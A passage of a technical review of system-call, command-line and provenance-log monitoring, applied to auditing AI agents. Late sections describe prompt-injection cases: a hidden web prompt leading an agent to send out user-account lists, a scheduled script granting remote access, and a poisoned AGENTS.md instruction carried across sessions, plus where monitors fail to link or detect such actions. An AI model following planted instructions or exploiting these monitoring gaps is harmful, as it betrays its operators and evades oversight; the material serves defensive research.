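At the end of the paper, Tan and Maxion say they knew of no analysis showing that the attacks had caused the unseen sequences. The six-call sequence might have been ordinary `sendmail` behaviour that the 112 test messages happened not to produce.

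### Adding the arguments

Someone who knows how a detector works may be able to write a program that imitates normal call sequences. Partly for this reason, Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003) examined the calls' arguments in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006) developed the approach further in *Anomalous System Call Detection* and compared it with detectors that use only call names. Their system ignores the order of calls and judges each one separately, by whether its arguments resemble those the program normally gives to that call.

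For text arguments such as file names, the system learns four things from normal runs: the usual length, the usual mix of common and rare characters, the usual structure, and whether the argument always takes one of a few fixed values. The length model is the simplest. If normal arguments have mean length μ and variance σ², then for an argument of length l, where l is greater than μ, the model calculates

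p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

This is an upper bound on the probability of a deviation that large, and it holds for any distribution of lengths. Suppose a program normally opens files whose names average 40 characters, with a variance of 100. A 60-character name gives a bound of 100/20² = 0.25, which is unremarkable, while a 540-character name gives 100/500² = 0.0004. Attackers who exploit a flaw in how a program handles text often have to supply a very long string, which may appear as an argument to `open` or `execve`.

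Mutz and colleagues tested the system on recordings that MIT Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999. These included 25 attacks on four programs, all of which gave the program more data than its memory buffer could hold. The other detectors in the comparison used the names of the calls but not their arguments:

| Detector | Attacks missed, of 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of calls, as in Forrest and colleagues | 3 | 208 |
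| Sets of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
| Clusters | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments of single calls | 0 | 39 |

Checking the calls' arguments produced fewer false alarms, as well as fewer misses, than checking call sequences. False alarms fell most for `sendmail`, from 75 to 8, and for the remote-login program `telnetd`, from 99 to 17. When the researchers installed the system on their own group's mail server, it raised 15 false alarms over five days and nearly 500,000 calls.

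The number of false alarms also depended on how the system combined the four judgments. When set to catch every attack, adding up the scores and applying a threshold produced about twice as many false alarms as using a Bayesian network, a probability model that can represent how one judgment affects the reliability of another. Here, the network gave less weight to the character mix of very short strings, which contain too few characters for reliable statistics.

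The test favoured detection based on arguments. Mutz and colleagues chose their four models after studying how known attacks appear in system-call arguments, and overlong or binary strings are among the easiest signs to recognise. They state that the system will miss an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones. They also excluded attacks that obtained secret information through misconfigured access settings, because these involve only normal use of the system. An agent that deletes customer 4471 instead of 2093 would be hard to detect for the same reason, since both numbers are ordinary arguments.

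Another limitation is that the system keeps one profile for each kind of call in a program. All of the program's `open` calls therefore contribute to the same profile of normal file names, whether the program is reading its settings or saving a user's mail. In *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*, Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007) proposed considering the context in which the program makes each call.

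### Raw calls and higher-level actions

Canali, Lanzi and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment closest to the choice between low-level and high-level records. Their study of Windows malware, *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection*, described the same recordings at different levels of abstraction. The team suspected that earlier researchers had chosen their models without much justification and tested them on too few harmless programs.

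They compared four kinds of basic unit, which they call atoms:

- **System calls**, such as `NtOpenFile`.
- **System calls with arguments**, such as `NtOpenFile` with the path of the file.
- **Actions**, such as `ReadFile` or `LoadLibrary`, which group similar system calls into one higher-level operation. Reading a file, for example, takes at least one call to open it and one or more to read its contents.
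- **Actions with arguments**, such as `LoadLibrary` with the name of the library, a file of shared code that the program loads.

They combined these atoms into patterns in three ways. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive atoms. A tuple also has a fixed order but allows other atoms in between. A bag requires only that all its atoms occur somewhere in the trace. They also nested these structures, for example in bags of tuples, and tried patterns of many lengths. In total, they tested 215 models containing more than 220 million patterns.

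Unlike the detectors for `sendmail`, these models learned from harmful examples as well as harmless ones. The researchers collected patterns from 6,000 malware samples, then removed every pattern that also occurred in 36 harmless programs or in the everyday activity of nine real users' computers. They tested the remaining patterns on the activity of a tenth computer and on 1,200 malware samples recorded on a different machine. They repeated this ten times, leaving out a different user's computer each time, and averaged the results. They counted false positives by application, not by run.

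The table shows the share of malware that the best model of each type detected when it flagged 1% of harmless applications. A dash means the paper gives no figure, generally because the model was too inaccurate.

| Structure | Calls | Calls with arguments | Actions | Actions with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-grams | 4.1% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 45.9% |
| Bags | 12.8% | 43.3% | – | 97.3% |
| Tuples | – | 28.0% | – | 99.2% |

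The best model overall used bags of two tuples, each containing two actions with arguments. It detected 99% of the unfamiliar malware with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. A model that used single tuples of the same kind did nearly as well, detecting 90% with no false positives.

Higher-level actions did worse than raw calls when both lacked arguments, as the information-theoretic argument would predict, but did better when both included them. A record of `LoadLibrary` is useless by itself because nearly every Windows program loads libraries, but the name of the library can be quite revealing.

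The benefit of actions also depended on the structure. Replacing calls with actions raised detection only from 43.3% to 45.9% for n-grams with arguments, but from 43.3% to 97.3% for bags. Canali and colleagues examined the patterns responsible for most detections and found that n-grams often contained common file and settings operations only because these were next to something unusual. Bags and tuples could leave them out. `LoadLibrary` dominated the good action models. In a trace of raw calls, loading a library is spread over many operations, so it is hard to express as a short pattern.

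These results favour keeping names and arguments together at a fairly high level, as a bespoke tool call does. They don't show that the malware had to use a high-level interface, because Canali and colleagues derived the actions from recorded system calls, using Microsoft's grouping of calls to help. A monitor can do the same with any low-level record if someone has worked out which calls belong to which action. This is feasible for reading files and loading libraries, but nobody has a standard list of the calls that make up "refund an order".

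Exact arguments can also be too specific. Some contain user names or machine identifiers, which would have separated the malware traces from the harmless ones for irrelevant reasons, so the researchers had to filter these out using recordings from several machines. Malware writers reuse code, so a library name found in one sample is likely to recur in another. But an agent that misuses its access to a customer database might never do so twice with the same arguments, so a detector could not rely on matching them exactly.

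### Why accuracy is non-linear

Canali and colleagues call accuracy non-linear because making a model more complex, or its patterns more specific, does not consistently raise or lower accuracy. For example, a model with longer patterns does not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. A longer pattern matches fewer programs than a shorter one, but changing the length also changes which patterns survive the filtering.

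Their example uses letters in place of system calls. A harmful program performs A B C D E, and a harmless one performs C A B E D B C. The harmful program contains the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. The first two also occur in the harmless program, so the model discards them and keeps CD and DE. A model of triples keeps all three from the harmful program, ABC, BCD and CDE, because none occurs in the harmless one. A new harmless program that performs A B C would trigger the model of triples but not the model of pairs, although each triple is more specific than the pairs inside it. A model of bags would be empty, because the harmless program contains all five letters.

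The experiments showed the same irregularity on a larger scale. Lengthening the patterns to about ten atoms could improve detection, but longer patterns fitted the training samples too closely and missed new malware. The alert threshold, the number of patterns a program must match to be flagged, had a large effect on some models and almost none on others. With n-grams of four calls with arguments, a threshold of one detected about 98% of malware but flagged almost 45% of harmless applications. Raising the threshold enough to nearly eliminate false alarms reduced detection to 35%. For bags of actions with arguments, raising the threshold from 1 to 1,000 reduced detection by less than 2.5 percentage points.

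Canali and colleagues conclude that developers cannot choose a good model by reasoning alone and have to test the alternatives on large collections of real data. The claim that a smaller or more uniform set of operations must be easier to monitor needs the same kind of testing.

### Call counts in 2026

Some detectors still use only the names of calls, and they can be very simple. Merilehto (2026), in *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, repeated an experiment by Fellicious and colleagues on a public collection of traces from about 330,000 malware samples and 10,000 harmless Windows programs. The traces cover 59 functions in the Windows library through which programs reach the kernel. The detector ignores the arguments and counts how often each function occurs in the first part of a trace. It passes these counts to a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision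 trees.

Counts of single calls worked best. With 2,500 calls from each program, they achieved an F1 score of 0.87, slightly higher than counts of consecutive pairs and well above counts of triples, which scored 0.71. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. Adding pairs and triples to the single counts made the result slightly worse. There were 5,483 different triples, most of them too rare for the random forest to learn much from. Using more than 2,500 calls brought no improvement, while using only 50 gave a score of 0.21.

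The order of calls was essential in the `sendmail` experiments because they compared a program with its own past behavior, and an attack could consist of familiar calls in an unfamiliar order. Merilehto compared thousands of programs, which differ much more in their overall use of system calls. Misuse of an agent could resemble either case. An agent that starts scanning the network would change its system-call totals, but one that reads a confidential file just before sending a routine email might not.

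The headline figures also make the detector look better than it would be on an ordinary computer. Its accuracy was 99.3%, but about 97% of the programs were malware, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 97%. Merilehto follows the original study in treating harmless programs as the positive class, so the recall of 83.4% means that the detector flagged about 17% of harmless programs as malware. A different threshold would reduce this share. At some settings on the paper's curves, the detector lets through more than 95% of harmless programs and less than 2% of the malware.

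## Recordings of ordinary computer use

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on how varied harmless behaviour is, and researchers who run a few programs for a few minutes see little of that variety. *AccessMiner* (Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2010) lists six earlier tests of malware detectors that ran 6 to 56 harmless programs, mostly for five minutes or less.

To get more realistic data, they installed a recorder on ten Windows XP computers, each belonging to a different person, and let the owners work as usual. Some were home computers, and others were used in offices, a computer lab or production. The recorder logged 79 kinds of system call, most of them for files, processes (running instances of programs) and the registry (the Windows database of settings). To protect privacy, it left out the data that programs read or wrote and disguised personal file paths. The team collected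 1.556 billion calls from 362,600 processes, which belonged to 242 applications.

### Call sequences from 242 applications

Lanzi and colleagues first tried sequences of calls without arguments, as in the `sendmail` experiments. But new malware has no earlier runs to compare with, so they needed a single model of harmless behaviour for all applications. The applications had too little in common for such a model, since all but two of the 242 produced sequences that appeared in no other application. Heavily used applications, such as Windows Explorer and Firefox, had the most unique sequences, so an unfamiliar sequence was mostly a sign that a program had run often.

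They then built a detector from sequences found only in malware, as Canali and colleagues did two years later, and tested it on each computer after training it on the other nine. The malware came from a collection of 10,838 samples. Sequences of three calls worked best. With a low alarm threshold, the detector caught most of the malware but also flagged almost 40% of the harmless applications. Higher thresholds reduced false alarms but also considerably reduced detection.

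### Which programs write where

Lanzi and colleagues built a second detector from the same recordings. Their access activity model ignores the order of calls and stores only which applications read, write or execute files in each folder, along with similar information for the registry. The idea is that harmless programs mostly write to their own folders and to temporary ones, whereas malware often tampers with other programs or with Windows itself. Part of such a model might look like this:

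| Folder | May read | May write | May execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\Program Files\Firefox` | Firefox | Firefox | Firefox |
| `C:\Program Files\Skype` | Skype | No program | Skype |
| `C:\Windows\system32` | Any program | Windows | Any program |

The model raises an alarm if any other program writes to Firefox's folder. It also raises one when Skype first updates itself, because Skype never wrote to its own folder during training.

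The model generalises from the recordings. If several applications read from the same folder, the model lets any program read there. If each subfolder belongs to a different application, as in `C:\Program Files`, the model treats the parent as a container. A program that nobody ran during training may use a new subfolder there, and after that no other program may touch it. Before training, the team removed 15 applications that read or executed files in more than a tenth of all folders. These included antivirus programs, desktop search tools and Windows services such as the command shell.

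The software had to derive the higher-level facts that the detector needed from a low-level recording. Programs often request full access to a file but only read it, so the software had to follow each file until the program closed it to determine what the program had done. Windows XP also has no single system call for starting a program from a file, so the software had to recognise a pattern of calls that open the file, load it into memory and start a thread.

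The table shows the average results on the computers left out of training:

| Version of the model | Malware detected | Harmless applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Files, all kinds of access | 66% | 14.8% |
| The same, without inactive malware | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| Files, writes only | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| Files, writes only, with manual rules | 89.5% | 0% |
| Files and registry, with manual rules | 91% | 0% |

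The rise from 66% to 90.4% came from changing which samples were tested. Many malware samples had crashed or exited early, so the team dropped those that neither wrote anything nor opened a network connection, which left 7,847. This seems reasonable, since an access model can't detect a program that does nothing. The change also casts doubt on the sequence detector's high detection rates, because that detector had apparently been flagging many samples that showed no harmful activity.

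The false-positive rate of zero is less convincing. The researchers traced the false alarms to software updates and their own recorder, and wrote rules to allow both. They also allowed all programs to write to a part of the registry that holds some security settings. They then reported results for the same ten computers. They argue that more training data would have made the file rules unnecessary, but 4.4% is a better estimate of the file model's false-positive rate on a new machine.

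In a follow-up paper, *Hypervisor-based malware protection with AccessMiner*, Fattori, Lanzi and colleagues (2015) moved the detector into a hypervisor, the layer of software that runs virtual machines, to protect it from intruders. They report a detection rate of about 90% with no false positives "in a stable environment". Detecting malware this accurately is harder on a computer where people or agents keep installing new software.

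### False alarms per process

Lanzi and colleagues counted false positives by application, so a hundred alarms about Firefox counted as one. They reasoned that an operator can exempt a harmless application after its first alarm. This works less well for agents, because exempting an agent's program also exempts its harmful sessions.

Counting by process gives a better idea of the workload. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but on these ten computers it would have produced

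0.01 × 362,600 = 3,626 false alarms

The false alarms come to about 360 per computer, over recordings of two to four days each. Suppose ten more processes had been malware and the detector had caught nine of them. Only nine of the 3,635 alarms would then be real, or about one in 400. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only nine false ones, which requires a false-positive rate of about 2.5 in 100,000.

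Typed commands cause the same difficulty. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) is about attackers who use programs already installed on a computer. The large corporate network in the study produced 250,000 different command lines in two hours. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 25 false alarms in that time.

### Weighted sequences on production computers

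In *System Call-based Detection of Malicious Processes*, Canzanese, Mancoridis and Kam (2015) came close to the rate in the calculation above using only short sequences of call names. They recorded more than 3.5 million traces on 55 Windows computers. Thirty-four of the computers were in homes, offices and public computer labs, and the other 21 formed an isolated test network on which the team ran more than 55,000 malware samples. They ran ordinary software there too, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the network.

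Their best detector counts how often each sequence of three calls occurs near the start of a process, takes logarithms so that very frequent sequences don't dominate, and gives extra emphasis to rare ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns a weight for each sequence from labelled examples of malware and harmless programs. It adds up the weighted counts to get a score s and converts this into a probability:

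P(malware) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a new program contains one sequence that adds 3 to its score because it is typical of malware, another that adds 1, and several ordinary ones that together subtract 5. The score is −1 and the estimated probability of malware is 0.27, well below any sensible alarm threshold. If the +3 sequence had appeared only in malware during training, a detector that raises an alarm at the first such sequence would have flagged the program.

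The researchers tested the detector on each computer in turn after training it on the others. It caught 92% of the malware and flagged 3.2 in every 100,000 harmless processes. These false alarms occurred on 13 of the 55 computers and came from 22 applications, most often hardware makers' monitoring and update programs. At the same rate, the ten computers in the earlier study would have produced about 12 false alarms instead of 3,626.

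The order of the calls mattered. When Canzanese and colleagues limited false positives to 1 in 100,000, no detector that used only the frequencies of single calls caught more than 30% of malware. About 100 million sequences of three calls are possible, but the best selection contained only 3,500. These included calls from every category the recorder covered, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which sequences would be useful.

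Several things could explain why short sequences did so much better here than in *AccessMiner*. Canzanese and colleagues had about ten times as many traces, and they counted false positives by process, so their rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% of applications. The weighting was probably important, because they also tested a detector much like Lanzi and colleagues', which looked for sequences seen only in malware, and it did poorly on the same data. Most of its sequences appeared in only one malware sample and didn't help to recognise others. Short recordings may also have helped, since Canzanese and colleagues used at most the first 1,500 calls of each process, and a program that runs for hours has many more chances to produce a suspicious sequence by accident.

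Both sequence detectors were trained on labelled malware, so access to such examples can't explain the difference between them. The access activity model, by contrast, was trained only on harmless programs. A detector trained only on normal behaviour has to treat anything sufficiently new as suspicious, while one also trained on malware can learn which kinds of new behaviour matter but may miss harm unlike its examples. The malware in this study began by installing itself, contacting remote servers and disabling security software, and the detector did best after about 1,000 calls, or a fifth of a second. An agent that refunds the wrong orders does none of those things, and few companies have thousands of recorded examples of such an error.

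### Commands that people type

Recordings of people's shell commands are a closer comparison for agents that work through a shell. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested whether a monitor could tell from such commands that someone else was using a person's account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. To protect privacy, they kept only the command names, so `more myfile` became `more`.

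The researchers chose 50 users as targets and trained the detectors on the first 5,000 commands of each. They then inserted blocks of 100 commands from the remaining users, who served as impostors, into the later data, without telling the people running the detectors where the blocks were. The impostors had been doing their own ordinary work, so they were harder to detect than an obvious attack.

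| Method | What it checks | False alarms | Impostor blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Rare or new commands | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer patterns, or frequencies if many commands are new | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | Repetition of earlier commands | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Sequence-Match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
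| IPAM | Predictions of the next command | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The first four methods were meant to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but all of them exceeded it. With thresholds adjusted to give 1%, the best methods missed about 70% of the impostor blocks. Although the uniqueness method ignores the order of commands, it did best at false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%. It benefited from the variety in people's habits. Almost half of the distinct commands in the training data came from only one user each, although these made up 3% of all the commands typed.

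*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, describes several flaws in the data. The logging system recorded each command when its program ended, not when the user typed it, so methods that rely on command order worked with a partly scrambled record. The collection periods ranged from days to months, and nobody knows whether the users had similar jobs. Later methods did better on the same data, and one missed 25% of impostor blocks with 1.3% false alarms. The survey also cites an experiment by Wang and Stolfo in which training only on a user's own commands worked about as well as adding examples from other people.

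Maxion (2003), in *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines*, studied the information that bare command names leave out, including options, arguments and the symbols that join commands. He used a different collection, recorded by Saul Greenberg, that kept the full command lines, and ran the same kind of classifier on full and shortened versions. According to Ben Salem and colleagues, the hit rate with full lines was more than 15% higher, and the false-alarm rate was about 21% higher. These are relative changes, so if the shortened version had caught 60 of 100 impostor blocks and raised 5 false alarms per 100 harmless ones, the full version would have caught at least 69 and raised about 6.

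When Maxion varied the threshold, the full command lines gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain the increase in both. This is fairly direct evidence for recording arguments, because only the record changed, not the users or the method. It doesn't show how much detail is best, since file names help to identify a person but a harmless user also keeps creating new ones.

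Anomaly detection on command lines is still difficult. In 2025, researchers at Sophos, a security company, called its false-positive rates "potentially catastrophic" when it is used alone. They now use it to find unusual command lines, have a language model label them, and add them to the training data of a separate classifier.

### From people and programs to agents

Detecting an impostor differs from detecting harm, because an impostor may type only harmless commands and an account's real owner may type a dangerous one. Liu and Buford (2023) make this distinction in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, which studies shell sessions from more than 15,000 users. Ben Salem and colleagues similarly separate masqueraders, who steal someone's identity, from traitors, who misuse their own legitimate access. They consider profiles of normal behaviour less useful against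 traitors, who can do harm while behaving much as usual. An agent that misuses its own tools is closer to a traitor than to a masquerader.

Some signs of an impostor are also normal for an agent. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, by Ben Salem and Stolfo, models how each user searches for things and treats departures from that pattern as signs of an impostor. An impostor may have to search for valuable files, while the account's owner knows where they are. But a coding agent also has to search when it starts work on an unfamiliar project, and it may do so at the start of every task.

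The access activity model has a similar problem. It works because programs like Firefox have their own folders and rarely need to write elsewhere, but an agent with a shell isn't limited to particular folders. Lanzi and colleagues removed the command shell and some other programs before training because they accessed too many folders. A designer could define permissions for each task instead of each program, so that an agent fixing a website could write only to the website's folder. This would catch an agent that altered another program's settings, but not one that damaged the website or sent its contents elsewhere over the network.

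Changing tasks made computer use hard to monitor even before AI agents. Ben Salem and colleagues describe a system by Nguyen, Reiher and Kuenning that profiled how users and programs accessed files and started other programs. Its developers found it unsuitable for detecting malicious insiders on laptops because activity there changed too much. Its method for detecting one type of attack also worked only on programs that always start the same few other programs. That was true of 92% of the programs they studied, but a general-purpose shell can start any program.

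Agents' commands are easier to record than people's. Liu and Buford had to separate typed commands from prompts, output and editing keystrokes, whereas an agent's application receives each command as a separate request. An operator can also run an agent on the same task a hundred times from the same starting point and measure how much the harmless runs differ. The recordings of people and their programs contain no such controlled repeats, so they can't show whether harmless runs of a single task would be similar enough for a harmful one to stand out.

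## Reconstructing events from audit logs

An auditor usually starts with a known event, such as a damaged file, and has to find out what caused it and what else the same cause affected. A large low-level log is easier to use for this than for detection, because the auditor can follow links from one event to the next instead of judging every entry. A detector has to pick out harmful behaviour without knowing whether anything has gone wrong.

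### From a log to a provenance graph

*WATSON* (Zeng, Chua and colleagues, 2021) describes each entry in a kernel log as a triple of a process, a system call, and the file, network connection or other process that the call acted on. For example, copying `secret.txt` to `Pro2.c` produces the triples (`cp`, read, `secret.txt`) and (`cp`, write, `Pro2.c`). A provenance graph joins such triples. Its nodes are processes, files and connections, and its arrows point the way the data moved, in this case from `secret.txt` to `cp` and from `cp` to `Pro2.c`.

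Suppose the shop's owner discovers that half the lines in the customer file are missing. A simplified log of that morning might look like this, with process numbers in brackets:

```
1  agent (310)    receives data from   supplier.example
2  agent (310)    writes               /srv/crm/clean.py
3  backup (288)   reads                /srv/crm/orders.csv
4  agent (310)    starts               python (342)
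5  python (342)   reads                /srv/crm/clean.py
6  python (342)   writes               /srv/crm/customers.csv
7  python (342)   reads                /srv/crm/prices.csv
```

The auditor starts at line 6 and reads upwards, listing everything that could have influenced the customer file. Process 342 wrote the file, so it goes on the list. Line 5 adds the script that the process read, and line 4 adds the agent that started the process. Line 3 involves nothing on the list. In line 2 the agent writes the script, and line 1 adds the supplier's website, which is outside the machine. Line 7 doesn't matter, because Python read the price list only after changing the customer file.

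This procedure is called backward tracking. Forward tracking starts from a cause, such as the website, and reads downwards to find everything it could have affected.

Both procedures find influences that were possible but may not have occurred. The seven lines would be the same whether the website contained a hidden instruction to delete customers or the agent downloaded a harmless catalogue and then wrote a faulty script.

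### Dependence explosion

If the agent had run all week and read 300 documents, backward tracking would put all 300 on the list. A kernel log records a process's inputs and outputs but not which input led to which output, so an investigator has to assume that every output depends on every earlier input. Researchers call this dependence explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) uses a staged attack to demonstrate the problem. A user kept an email program and the Firefox browser open for 29 minutes, viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email contained a link that led to a malicious program. Tracing that program back led to Firefox and then to 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered the program.

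Timestamps were not enough to identify which connection the file came from, because Firefox hands file saving to a separate part of the program, which may write the file some time later. The connection closest in time to the saved file was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and when the file was saved.

Lee and colleagues divided each process into smaller units. A long-running program typically runs in a loop, in which it waits for an event, handles it and waits again. They found such loops in all 94 of the long-running programs they examined. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a unit, which might correspond to one email or one web request. It finds the loops by observing a few ordinary runs, then modifies the program to add a log entry for each new unit.

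One unit often passes work to another through memory, so BEEP also logs the memory operations involved. Suppose a program receives data from site A in one unit and from site B in another. The unit that handled site B writes a request to memory, and a later unit reads it and starts a process that writes a file. Backward tracking goes from the file to the later unit, then to the request in memory, then to site B. It doesn't link the file to site A, although the same program received data from both sites.

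The table compares the graphs from three staged investigations:

| Investigation | Ordinary kernel log | Log divided into units |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious program from an email link | 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections | 10 processes, 2 files, 6 connections |
| Altered command history | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |
| Leaked document | 2 processes, 11 files, 38 connections | 2 processes, 4 files, 1 connection |

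In the second case, an intruder edited the file where the shell stores a user's past commands. Every new shell reads that file when it starts, so the ordinary analysis treated everything the user did afterwards as a possible result of the break-in. In the third case, an employee opened three secret files in a text editor and copied text from one of them into a web page. Dividing the editor's activity into units showed which file he had copied from.

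The graphs in these cases were about 41 times smaller on average. Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day of someone's ordinary computer use. Those graphs were 13.5 times smaller, which is probably a better guide to everyday investigations. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger. But it has to modify each program, and it can miss a link between units that never occurred in the practice runs. *MPI* (2017) describes an alternative in which annotations in a program mark its high-level tasks. It produced cleaner graphs than BEEP and added much less running time and storage.

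An agent also runs in a loop, but its rounds aren't independent, because the application sends the conversation so far to the model each time. A document that the model read in round 2 can influence a command in round 40. BEEP could rule out site A because no data passed from it to the file. In an agent's conversation, data does pass from earlier rounds to later ones, and no log shows whether it influenced a given command. A designer could separate tasks by starting a new conversation for each one, provided the agent doesn't carry notes between them.

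### Adding the application's own log

Even a precise graph of files and processes contains no order numbers or user names. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) adds this information from the logs that ordinary programs already keep.

In the paper's main example, an attacker types a database command into a form on a shopping website, steals passwords and then defaces the home page. The database's log contains the command but not where it came from. The web server's log contains visitors' addresses but not the command, because the server doesn't log what people enter in forms. The kernel log connects the two programs, but it doesn't show which of thousands of requests led to the command. By combining all three logs, an investigator can trace the command to the page with the faulty form, and from there to the attacker's address.

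OmegaLog analyses each program in advance to find the messages it can log and their possible orders. While the program runs, a kernel module marks every message with the time and the ID of the process that wrote it. During an investigation, OmegaLog uses the messages to divide the process's activity into units and attaches each message to its unit. The programs need no changes, and those tested ran 4% slower on average.

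This approach depends on developers having logged the right events. Hassan and colleagues found suitable messages in the main loops of 64 of 79 long-running programs. Twelve of the other 15 were media players, PDF readers and image tools. None of the PDF readers logged the opening of a new file.

The extra information can help an investigator conclude more. In another test, someone downloaded a confidential file from a misconfigured file server. Dividing the server's activity into units would have been enough to find the address that received the file, but the server's own messages also identified the user account.

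A bespoke tool can provide the same kind of message for an agent. A log entry for `refund_order` contains the order number and marks where the refund begins and ends. The kernel log shows what the tool's code did on the machine between those points. A shell command also marks a beginning and an end, but its text may not identify the order.

Hassan and colleagues assume that an attacker hasn't taken control of the program that writes the messages, since a compromised program could log false ones. OmegaLog also works less well on programs that handle several requests at once and log only at the end of each. The same problem could arise with an agent that runs several tools in parallel, unless each entry carries an identifier for its call.

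### Inferring actions from system calls

If nobody kept a higher-level log, an investigator can try to infer the actions from the kernel log, but the amount of data makes this hard to do by hand. When Zeng and colleagues installed a single software package, the kernel log grew by more than 50,000 events.

Their system, WATSON, learns what events mean from the context in which they occur. It represents each process, type of system call and object as a list of 64 numbers. During training, it adjusts the numbers so that, for a typical event, the process plus the call comes close to the object:

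distance = |process + call − object|

A shell starting the text editor `vim` had a distance of 0.42, whereas `vim` starting a shell had a distance of 6.24. The second event came from an attack that exploited a flaw in the editor. The method also works when names vary. A compiler gives its temporary files random names, but the same programs create, read and delete them each time, so the files end up with similar numbers.

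WATSON then follows the data from file to file, combines the numbers for all the events along the way, and groups similar results. An analyst needs to examine and name only one example from each group, which reduced the amount of log data to inspect roughly a hundredfold.

Zeng and colleagues tested WATSON on 17 ordinary routines, such as compiling a program, and eight attacks. Given one example of each, it searched 5,280 sessions for more and achieved an average F1 score of 92.8%. It missed 4 of the 80 malicious sessions and mistook 2 of the 5,200 harmless ones for attacks. These results show that WATSON can recognise an attack it has seen before, but they are less informative about new attacks, because the malicious sessions were the same eight attacks, each performed ten times by the team's engineers. Among the ordinary routines, WATSON confused uploading a program written in `vim` with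 uploading one written in `vi`, a very similar editor.

*Exploring Syscall-Based Semantics Reconstruction of Android Applications* (Nisi, Bianchi and Fratantonio, 2019) attempted the harder task of identifying every individual high-level call. Android apps use the phone through a large set of functions, known as an API, for tasks such as sending a text message. The researchers modified a phone to record calls to these functions as well as system calls. They then ran 750 apps for five minutes each and collected more than 40 million API calls and 13 million system calls.

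Of the 4,630 API functions in the recordings, 1,730 never made a system call, so they don't appear in a kernel log. Another 2,061 produced different system calls on different occasions. Sometimes several functions produced the same sequence of system calls.

The researchers' best method first removed routine calls, such as memory management, and then looked for the longest known sequence that fitted the trace. It covered 61.5% of the trace, and 46.9% of its matches were correct. Counting a match as correct if it named any function from the right package (a broad group of related functions) raised that share only to 49.3%.

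The test was fairly lenient. The sequences came from the same collection of recordings as the test traces, and a match counted as correct if the right function was one of several candidates. On the other hand, the method compared only the names of system calls, and file paths and other arguments might have distinguished between some of the candidates.

The functions without system calls probably matter less for auditing than their number suggests, since a function that never contacts the kernel can't change a file or send a message by itself. Ambiguity among the functions that do make system calls is a bigger problem. A company can log both tool calls and system calls, but if it records only system calls, it can't rely on recovering the tool calls later, so it's better to record them when they happen.

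### Connecting system calls to a model's output

For an agent, the higher-level record includes what the model wrote before each action. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues released in August 2025, captures this text without support from the agent's application. It reads messages between the application and the model where the encryption software handles them unencrypted, and it records system activity in the kernel.

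AgentSight links the two records in three ways:

- **Process ancestry.** It keeps a family tree of the processes that the agent starts, so it can include the actions of a program that a shell command launched.
- **Time.** It looks for system events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response.
- **Matching arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both the model's output and the system calls.

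Suppose the model writes a `sed` command that deletes line 4471 from `/srv/crm/customers.csv`, and a moment later a `sed` process descended from the agent opens that file. The file name, process ancestry and timing all match, so the link between the command and the file access is strong. If the agent instead runs a Python script that computes the file name, the name may not appear in the model's output, which leaves only ancestry and timing. The choice of interface therefore affects how easily software can match the model's output to the audit log.

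The recorder AgentSight increased the running time of Anthropic's agent Claude Code by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three programming tasks, an average of 2.9%. The figure for each task comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without.

The evidence that it helps investigators consists of three case studies. In the first, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The instructions that came with the program directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. This was the attack whose 521 events AgentSight merged into 37. From those, a second language model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the third, six agents delayed one another by trying to use the same files. Zheng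 and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and three examples can't show how often the links are wrong.

Ancestry and time also fail when an action happens long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (October 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and schedule it. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker remote access. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds.

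AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling whatever the agent touches. The kernel creates a label for each new, independent prompt that the application sends the model. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label, as does any file that such a process writes. A process that later opens or runs the file also gets the label, even if it has no other connection to the agent. Network connections carry labels in a similar way.

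In a test of the scheduler attack, AgentLoupe made 165 log entries and traced the late network connection to the conversation in which the agent had written the script. In a second test, one session added a harmful instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. A later session followed that instruction in response to an ordinary request. The label on the file linked the two sessions.

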